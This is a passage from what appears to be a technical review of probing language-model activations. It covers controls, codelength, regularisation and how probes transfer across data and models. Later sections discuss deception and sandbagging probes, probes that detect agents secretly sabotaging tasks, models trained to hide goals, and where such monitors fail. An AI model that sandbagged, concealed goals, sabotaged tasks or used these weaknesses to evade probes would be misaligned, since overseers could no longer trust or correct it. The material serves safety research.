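The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so it could have memorised words in the real task, though this doesn't show that it did. One hint is that it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps by combining separate clues for names and plurals. But it was better than the linear probe at telling nouns from adjectives. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe misleads less often overall.

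The small network was almost as accurate on the real task, so the thousand units were unnecessary. Training on fewer examples or penalizing large weights more strongly could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but mostly didn't help.

### How selectivity changes the preferred layer

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that reads ELMo's embeddings. These are the results for linear probes.

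| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. This is plausible, but the second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the control. A layer that made words harder to identify would gain selectivity in the same way, even if it added no grammatical information. Conditional probing, which accounts for the information already in the embeddings, put the first layer slightly ahead.

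### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. They also note that the control removes ambiguity, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. They prefer to keep the real labels and degrade the activations, for example by replacing each one with a fixed vector for its word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two approaches equivalent as long as the control is random.

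In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. If this were true, control accuracy would not depend on the activations. They compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights, using both ordinary probes and a learned prompt. The prompt is a series of trained vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

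| Method | Trained model: real task | Trained model: control | Random model: real task | Random model: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 to 67 points when the weights were random, so it also measures how easily each word can be identified from the activations. The two baselines give conflicting results for the learned prompt. It has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, but on the random model its accuracy is barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt learns little by itself, but the prompt works through the model's layers, and random layers may prevent it from learning.

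Selectivity also depends on the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of a sentence's grammatical tree. These properties depend on context, so a random label attached to each word was easier to decode than the true one. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a model can have learned something about a property even when selectivity is negative.

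### Adapting controls to other properties

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words best. A property of a whole text, such as deception, has no single word to which a researcher could attach a random label. Many studies instead shuffle the labels across all examples, but then no probe can beat chance on new examples, however much it can memorise, because each label is random and independent. *Reasoning Theater* reports that its attention probe fell to chance when trained on random labels and takes this as evidence that the probe was not doing the task itself. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because any probe would have fallen to chance. Shuffling is still useful for catching leaks between the training and test data.

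Random labels measure memorisation only if they follow a rule that also holds in the test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found such a rule for activations from written reasoning. They copied the activation at each reasoning token into another run of the same question, where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early reasoning tokens lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the token's position.

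Each of 25 tasks had two control probes. In the origin control, all activations at a position share one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but nothing else. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Within-position control |
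|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The real probe beat the within-position control on every task in both models, so position explains only a small part of its performance. Question difficulty may also contribute. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from a question in the same part of the data but pooled scores across questions, so a probe that recognised easy questions could still do well. Computing the AUROC within each question would test this.

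### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice can send a label in −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

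Bob has no probe at the start, so Alice sends the first block of labels without one, at log₂(K) bits each for K classes. Both then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ log₂(K) − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The table shows an invented example with 800 yes-or-no labels.

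| Labels sent | Easy property: bits per label | Easy property: total | Hard property: bits per label | Hard property: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All | | 290 | | 390 |

The probes do equally well on the last block, but the hard property takes 100 more bits to encode because its probe learned more slowly. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount sent each time. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison using a network with two hidden layers.

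| ELMo activations | Accuracy: real task | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real task | Kilobits: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy: whether the first or second layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random starting point, while their codelengths stayed well apart. Codelength favours the first layer, but subtracting the real task's codelength from the control's would again favour the second, by 602 kilobits to 419. Measuring in bits therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement over ELMo, which comes from whether to subtract a control.

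A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Pareto Probing* that the number of bits depends on an assumption about which weights are likely, and a researcher could choose one that favours a particular probe. The online code avoids this choice, but its result depends on the block sizes and training settings, so these have to be the same in every comparison.

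### Models with random weights

Another baseline is to repeat the analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Probes trained on such models can score well. Voita and Titov randomised everything in ELMo above the embeddings, and their probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer and 91.3% for the embeddings alone. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, and the probe can learn to use it. The codelengths differed more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one.

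Current models show the same effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detects concepts from a few raw coordinates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. The random baseline can also be near chance if the property takes real computation. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), small transformers learn to follow a chain of links between 16 nodes, and probes predict which node comes next. On an untrained model, the probes' accuracy was within 0.008 of chance.

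*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the trained model with many randomly initialised copies. The title refers to a study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces a similar error by predicting the sentiment of film reviews from a randomly initialised BERT. If training had no effect, the chance that the trained model would score higher than all of 19 random copies is at most 1 in 20. Randomising only some layers, or using a partly trained model, can narrow down where the information comes from.

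A researcher can also keep the trained model and use random directions in place of the probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. In six models, the individual random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more. The average over random directions would not show this, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the average is always about 0.5. For Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, the best random direction did nearly as well as the probe.

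### Fitting with more coordinates than examples

With more coordinates than examples, logistic regression without a penalty usually has no best solution, because the probe can separate its training data perfectly. Suppose every positive example has a weighted sum of 1 and every negative one −1. The average loss is then 0.31. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't move the boundary but cuts the loss to 0.00005, so the optimiser can keep lowering the loss by increasing the weights without limit. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, stops this growth.

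The strength of the penalty, λ, affects accuracy. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tuned it on validation data for every layer of six models and six datasets, including sarcasm and hate speech. Accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6%, 3.1 points higher than with λ fixed at one divided by the number of training examples. This fixed value is equivalent to the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, so many published probes may be under-regularised. The mean difference on raw activations scored 4.0 points lower than the tuned probe, and xRFM, a more flexible nonlinear method, scored 0.3 points lower. At least on these datasets, tuning a linear probe helped more than replacing it with a more complex method.

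Tuning also made the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples and refitted the probes. The median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. The mean difference was even more stable on average. Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that their probes' weights varied more between folds than the mean difference did. For the least similar pair of folds, the median cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes and 0.99 for the mean difference. A researcher who wants to use the direction for steering should therefore report its stability as well as the probe's accuracy.

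The random seed determines how the data are split, which affects every probe, and where training starts, which affects neural network probes but not a fully converged logistic regression with a penalty. Repeating the fit with several seeds shows whether a difference between two probes is larger than the variation between seeds.

### How many examples a comparison needs

To compare two probes on the same test set, a researcher needs to count only the examples on which exactly one of them is right. If probe A alone is right on 30 examples and probe B alone on 15, McNemar's test gives

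(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0,

which exceeds the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. On 1,000 test examples, this is a difference of only 1.5 points in accuracy.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose running a small pilot and then using a theoretical error bound to calculate how much training data the full comparison needs. In their example with 4,096 coordinates, a margin of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples. However, they count 2³² × 4,097 possible classifiers, whereas 4,097 weights of 32 bits each allow 2^(32 × 4,097). With the correct count, the same bound requires more than 70 million examples. In their experiments, the test did detect the difference more than 80% of the time at the recommended sizes (a power above 0.8). The method may be a useful rule of thumb, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the sizes it recommends are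 large enough.

### Training with a handful of positive examples

A company may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only three confirmed cases of the behaviour it wants to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether to train a probe on all the ordinary (negative) examples or only as many as there are positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails in Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, with 340. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally.

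They compared linear probes, probes on 1,024 sparse-autoencoder features, and probes that measure whether an activation is closer in direction to the average positive example or the average negative one. They tried each type with four pooling rules and added an attention probe, for a total of 13 probes. The linear and feature probes gave more weight to errors on the rarer class. The next table shows how much training on all the negatives improved on training with balanced classes, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

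| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

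The mean difference suggests why the gain is limited. If activations vary equally in both classes, with variance σ² along some direction, chance errors in the mean difference along it have variance

σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.40σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20σ², the same as with ten of each. Extra negatives can therefore help about as much as doubling a balanced dataset, but the noise from the few positives remains.

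Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse on average, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails. Probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

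These results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and the advantage of extra negatives mostly disappeared on text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim also fixed the probes' settings in advance and used no validation set, so they could identify the five best probes only from the test results. A company with three positive examples would have to choose a probe without those results.

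### Which control catches which error

Most of the controls below reuse stored activations, so they require little extra computation. The main exception is the model with random weights, which has to process all the texts to produce its own activations.

| Control | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Gives each word or position a fixed random label and retrains the probe | The probe can score well by memorising |
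| Labels shuffled within groups | Shuffles the real labels among examples with the same position, topic or template | The score comes from the shared trait |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer | Test examples leak into training, or the best of many scores is high by luck |
| Random weights | Probes an untrained model with the same architecture | The architecture or embeddings produce a score credited to training |
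| Random directions | Scores the data along many random directions and checks the spread | The classes differ so much that almost any direction separates them |
| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier that counts words | The wording gives the label away |
| Probes of several sizes | Compares linear and nonlinear probes on the same data | A linear probe misses a nonlinear encoding, or a large probe does most of the work |
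| Codelength or a learning curve | Trains on increasing amounts of data | Equal final scores hide a large difference in how easy the property is to learn |
| Several seeds and splits | Repeats the fit and reports the variation | The ranking of probes or layers depends on chance |

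## Testing the probe on new data, new prompts and new models

A probe can pass every control above and still fail on text from another source, for three possible reasons. The probe may rank the new examples correctly but have the wrong threshold, which takes minutes to reset. The property may lie along a different direction, in which case the probe needs new training data. Or the new activations may lack the property in a form the probe can use, in which case more training data won't help.

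### Diagnosing a failure with a fresh probe

Suppose the positive training examples are centred at (1, 0) and the negative ones at (−1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The probe flags every text whose first coordinate is above 0. On held-out data from the same source, it flags 84% of positives and 16% of negatives, with an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows its results on three kinds of new data.

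| What went wrong | New centres (positive, negative) | Old probe flags (positives, negatives) | Old probe's AUROC | Fresh probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | (4, 0), (2, 0) | 100%, 98% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The direction moved | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The information is gone | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training a fresh probe on labelled examples of the new data helps show why an old probe fails there. The fresh probe uses the same layer, classifier and number of training examples as the old one, and its AUROC is measured on new examples that weren't used for training. If only the old probe's threshold is wrong, its AUROC stays the same even though it flags almost everything. If its AUROC falls, either the direction that separates the classes has changed or the activations lack the information the probe needs. A fresh probe can recover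 a high AUROC only if the direction has changed and the information is still there.

In practice, a probe often fails for more than one reason. If the old probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 on new data, and a new probe trained on that data reaches 0.85, then roughly 0.15 of the loss comes from the old probe's direction and 0.10 from information that is missing or harder to read.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) shows that a threshold set on one dataset can fail on another. The paper tests mean-difference probes on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that contain the same alarming words. The probes' AUROC was about 0.98, but a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts. Setting the threshold on safe XSTest prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, and the probes still caught 86% of the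 unsafe requests.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides a comparison for the case where the direction changes between datasets. A probe trained to detect deception in role-play had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while a probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so most of the information needed to detect sandbagging was available to a linear probe.

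Showing that information is missing is harder. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small models to bring their activations closer to what a natural language autoencoder could reconstruct. The models predicted text as well as before, but both the old probes and newly trained ones were less accurate. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the probes were linear, so it might have survived in a nonlinear form.

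A high score from a fresh probe may come from a shortcut that exists only in the new data, so the text-only baseline has to be run again there. A low score doesn't prove that the model handles the new data badly, because these data may contain less information about the property. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), probes explained 64% of the variance in one statistical quantity before a shift and 40% after it. The drop could mean that the model handled the new data worse or that the data contained less information about the quantity.

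### Writing style, subject and dataset

Most tests on a new dataset change the style, the topic and the way people wrote the examples at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to change one thing at a time. They took 500 US medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They then trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell right answers from wrong ones in the textbook versions. The probes' AUROC on new textbook questions averaged 0.775.

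| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Clinical notes, with their abbreviations and sentence fragments, caused the largest drop in every model. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three styles other than textbook prose and lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. On 84 questions that patients had posted online, the probes worked only in the two larger models, where AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680, compared with 0.606 and 0.542 in the smaller models.

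The difference between the effects of changing the style and changing the dataset is less certain than it looks in the table. Mishra and colleagues reported the layer with the best test score for each style, but kept the layer fixed when they changed the dataset. With other ways of choosing the layer, the score dropped by 0.08 to 0.16 when the style changed. A new style may therefore lower the score as much as moving to MMLU-medical does, though not as much as moving to MedMCQA.

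On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the probes' AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. The question format isn't the reason, since rewriting 100 questions as MedQA-style case descriptions only changed the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues suspect that MedMCQA's wrong answers are more tempting, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes. The models may also know fewer of the answers, which would lower any probe's score.

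Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. In one model, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

### Increasing the distance from the training data

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They fixed the test data and the number of training examples, and made the training data less and less similar to the test data. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe is a small neural network of the kind Azaria and Mitchell introduced. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers from most to least reliable as well as possible, and 0 is chance.

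| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The last column uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, without a probe. On Llama, only one of the eleven probing methods beat this baseline in any of the shifted settings, by 0.02. A team that tested only on the original dataset would have chosen the middle-layer probe instead.

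Results on the original dataset also understate how much the choice of layer matters. The middle layer was ahead by 0.09 there, but by 0.49 after training on several datasets from a different task. For longer answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less in every shifted setting. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, which suggests that the information was still present but its direction had changed.

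Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers and found that 54% had tested only one type of shift. No two papers used the same combination of new datasets. This helps explain why some researchers call such probes robust and others call them brittle.

### Why results on deception disagree

The deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did very well on new scenarios in Llama-3.3-70B. Three of their datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, allow a stricter test in which a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. In five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, such probes had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset. Across the 30 transfers to another dataset, the average AUROC was 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagged responses as less deceptive than honest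 ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

Reversing the scores would give 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them requires labels from the new dataset. Fresh probes trained on sandbagging data reached at least 0.99 even in the smallest model, which is suspiciously high. The sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers and the role-play examples are free dialogue, so the fresh probes may rely on a cue in the format.

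Yoo and Skapars looked for a better direction within the role-play data. They computed the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which these activations vary most, and restricted the probe to a subset of them. To choose the subset, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset, stopping after 8 to 15 components on average. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data.

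| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to transfer | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The search isn't a practical method, because it uses labels from the new dataset, and anyone who has those could train a new probe instead. It does show that the role-play data contain a direction that transfers and that ordinary fitting misses it. Neither picking the components with the largest weights in the original probe nor picking those with the most variance found this direction. The language model chose components without new labels, using descriptions of the training examples at either end of each one. Its choice closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

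In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for probes that detect hallucinations. Raw activations were hard to beat on familiar data, but compressed features held up better under distribution shift.

Small differences in setup can greatly change how well a probe transfers. The role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars started from had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B. In the five-model test, a role-play probe on the same model had 0.157. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15, which an earlier analysis had found best for transfer, while the other probe used a layer at about 28% of the depth. The layer may not be the only cause of the gap, but a single transfer score isn't enough to show whether deception probes work.

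Another approach is to train different probes for different types of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the same facts under honest and dishonest instructions, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done, but varied the instructions to target types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma-2-9B's own responses.

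| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing its results. When they picked the probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types. Matching therefore helps, though less than the table implies. Fresh probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so even probes with well-matched instructions miss much of the difference that a probe can detect, though some of that difference may again be specific to each dataset.

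The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC among 2,000 probes, while the layer and the choice of facts explained about 3% each. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the wording would matter just as much if the probes detected compliance or role-play.

### Probes that caught sabotage

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something it has reason to believe. They then tested probes on AI agents that carried out an ordinary computing task while secretly pursuing a harmful second one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the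 SHADE-Arena tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. On the BashArena tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

The difference was larger at a low false positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and 1% false positives, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor built on Kimi K3. But the researchers had told the agents to pursue the second task, and the text monitors could not see the agents' system prompts or reasoning. The agents' activations could carry information from these instructions, which may explain part of the probe's advantage. Detecting the instructions alone would not have been enough, because steps before the sabotage began counted as negatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, so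 these detection rates don't show whether a threshold would work on other data.

Several things distinguish this success from the failures above.

- The training data cover 28 families of situations. The failed probes learned from one.
- Many conversations combine an honest or dishonest first reply with a true or false answer to a follow-up question. Neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the first reply reveals the label by itself.
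- The follow-up question turns a step of computer work into a short exchange like those in the training data, so the shift is smaller than it looks.
- The models are much larger. On Qwen3.5-2B, changing the follow-up question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

Using a more complex probe mattered less on most models. Averaged linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the others on the larger models, except on Kimi K3, where they reached 0.89 and probes that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98. AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Every subset contained all 28 families, so the increase came from more examples rather than more variety.

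The same probes were less reliable at detecting hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight copies of a Qwen model that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five copies, and was 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the other three. A score based on the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

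### Text that the model did not write

When a behaviour is rare, researchers have to train the probe on text from people or other models, but a monitor is usually applied to on-policy text, which the monitored model wrote itself. If the probe then fails, the cause may be the change of author or the change of subject. To find out which, a researcher needs answers to the same prompts from both the model and another author. Training a probe on each set of answers and testing it on both gives four scores. The researcher can then compare the drop in score from changing only the author with the drop from changing only the dataset.

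The deception results allow a rough version of this comparison. In the test on five small models, Llama-3.3-70B had written all the training and test text. Transfer still failed, so a change of dataset is enough to break a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the author and the setting. None of the models they probed had written more than 3% of the training data, and all the sabotage came from the agents themselves, yet the probes worked. So a probe trained on other authors' text can still work, at least with data this varied. Where they included on-policy text, they added text from other authors to the same families so that a probe couldn't use authorship to predict the label.

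### New versions of a model

Developers often replace a model with a successor built from the same base. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a base model's probe for harmful requests still works on its distilled successor. The successors were trained on about 800,000 texts curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to its successor and compared it with a newly trained probe. The table gives AUROCs on XSTest and the angle between the two models' mean-difference directions.

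| Base model | Old probe on base | Old probe on distilled model | Fresh probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

On versions trained to follow instructions, AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027, with rotations of 17° to 34°. Training a new probe would have raised AUROC by at most 0.033 in any of the eight cases.

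A rotation of 30° sounds large, but its effect on AUROC is modest. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, rotating the direction by an angle θ reduces d to d·cos θ. At 30° the probe keeps 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The old probes did better than this on the distilled models and kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation probably lies at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

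The threshold transferred less well. On OR-Bench, a separate collection, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When applied to the distilled models with the same threshold, these probes flagged 38% to 68%, even though AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. The probes' lead over a text-only classifier was also smaller on OR-Bench, at as little as 0.03 compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, which shows how much they depended on wording.

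Further training can make a probe fail. In Dingeto's experiments, probes on models that were still training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, because a linear map between the old and new activations, plus a constant shift, fully restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting this map required running the same texts through both versions of the model, but no labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. It is unclear why these probes failed so quickly when those of Tsatsos survived a much heavier intervention, so a probe needs to be tested on each new version of a model.

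Optimising a model or its inputs against a fixed probe can make the probe fail even if the classes remain separable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this when optimising the model.

### Moving a probe to another model family

A probe for Llama can't run directly on Gemma, because the two models use different coordinates and often different numbers of them. Alpman and Altun translated probes between six models from four families. They ran both models on the same 600 unlabelled sentences and found the rotation R that minimises

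Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i after subtracting each model's average. If w is the old probe's direction, R w is the new one. The next table compares the results with mean-difference probes trained on the new model itself.

| Property | Trained on the new model | Translated mean difference | Translated logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
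| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The mean difference transferred better than logistic regression on all four. Logistic regression relies more on directions in which the activations vary little, and these match poorly between models. Similarly, in the medical study, the mean difference beat logistic regression by 0.070 on clinical notes. More flexible maps between the models matched the unlabelled sentences more closely than the rotation did but transferred worse, even with 20,000 sentences. They shrank the low-variance directions that the probe still used.

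Sycophancy labels, by contrast, depend on whether the new model changes its answer to agree with the user, and different models do so on different prompts. A translated probe may therefore predict the old model's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the new one.

Translation is mainly useful when the original labelled texts are no longer available. Alpman and Altun estimate that a translated probe performs about as well as a new probe trained on 4 labelled examples on XSTest, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. A team that still has its training data, or can label a hundred texts, will usually do better with a new probe.

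### Batch size and numerical precision

Even with the same model and text, activations can differ slightly between servers, because graphics processors round their results and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many texts they process at once. Khatri trained 768 probes for spam and film-review sentiment in one configuration and ran them in others, using batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts and 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

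At the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Verdicts on generated text were less stable, and by the 20th generated token 2.8% differed between runs. Khatri found that the rate was 0.15% where the compared tokens were the same and 12.9% where the runs had produced different text. In the latter case, rounding had led the model to choose a different word, so the probe was then applied to different text.

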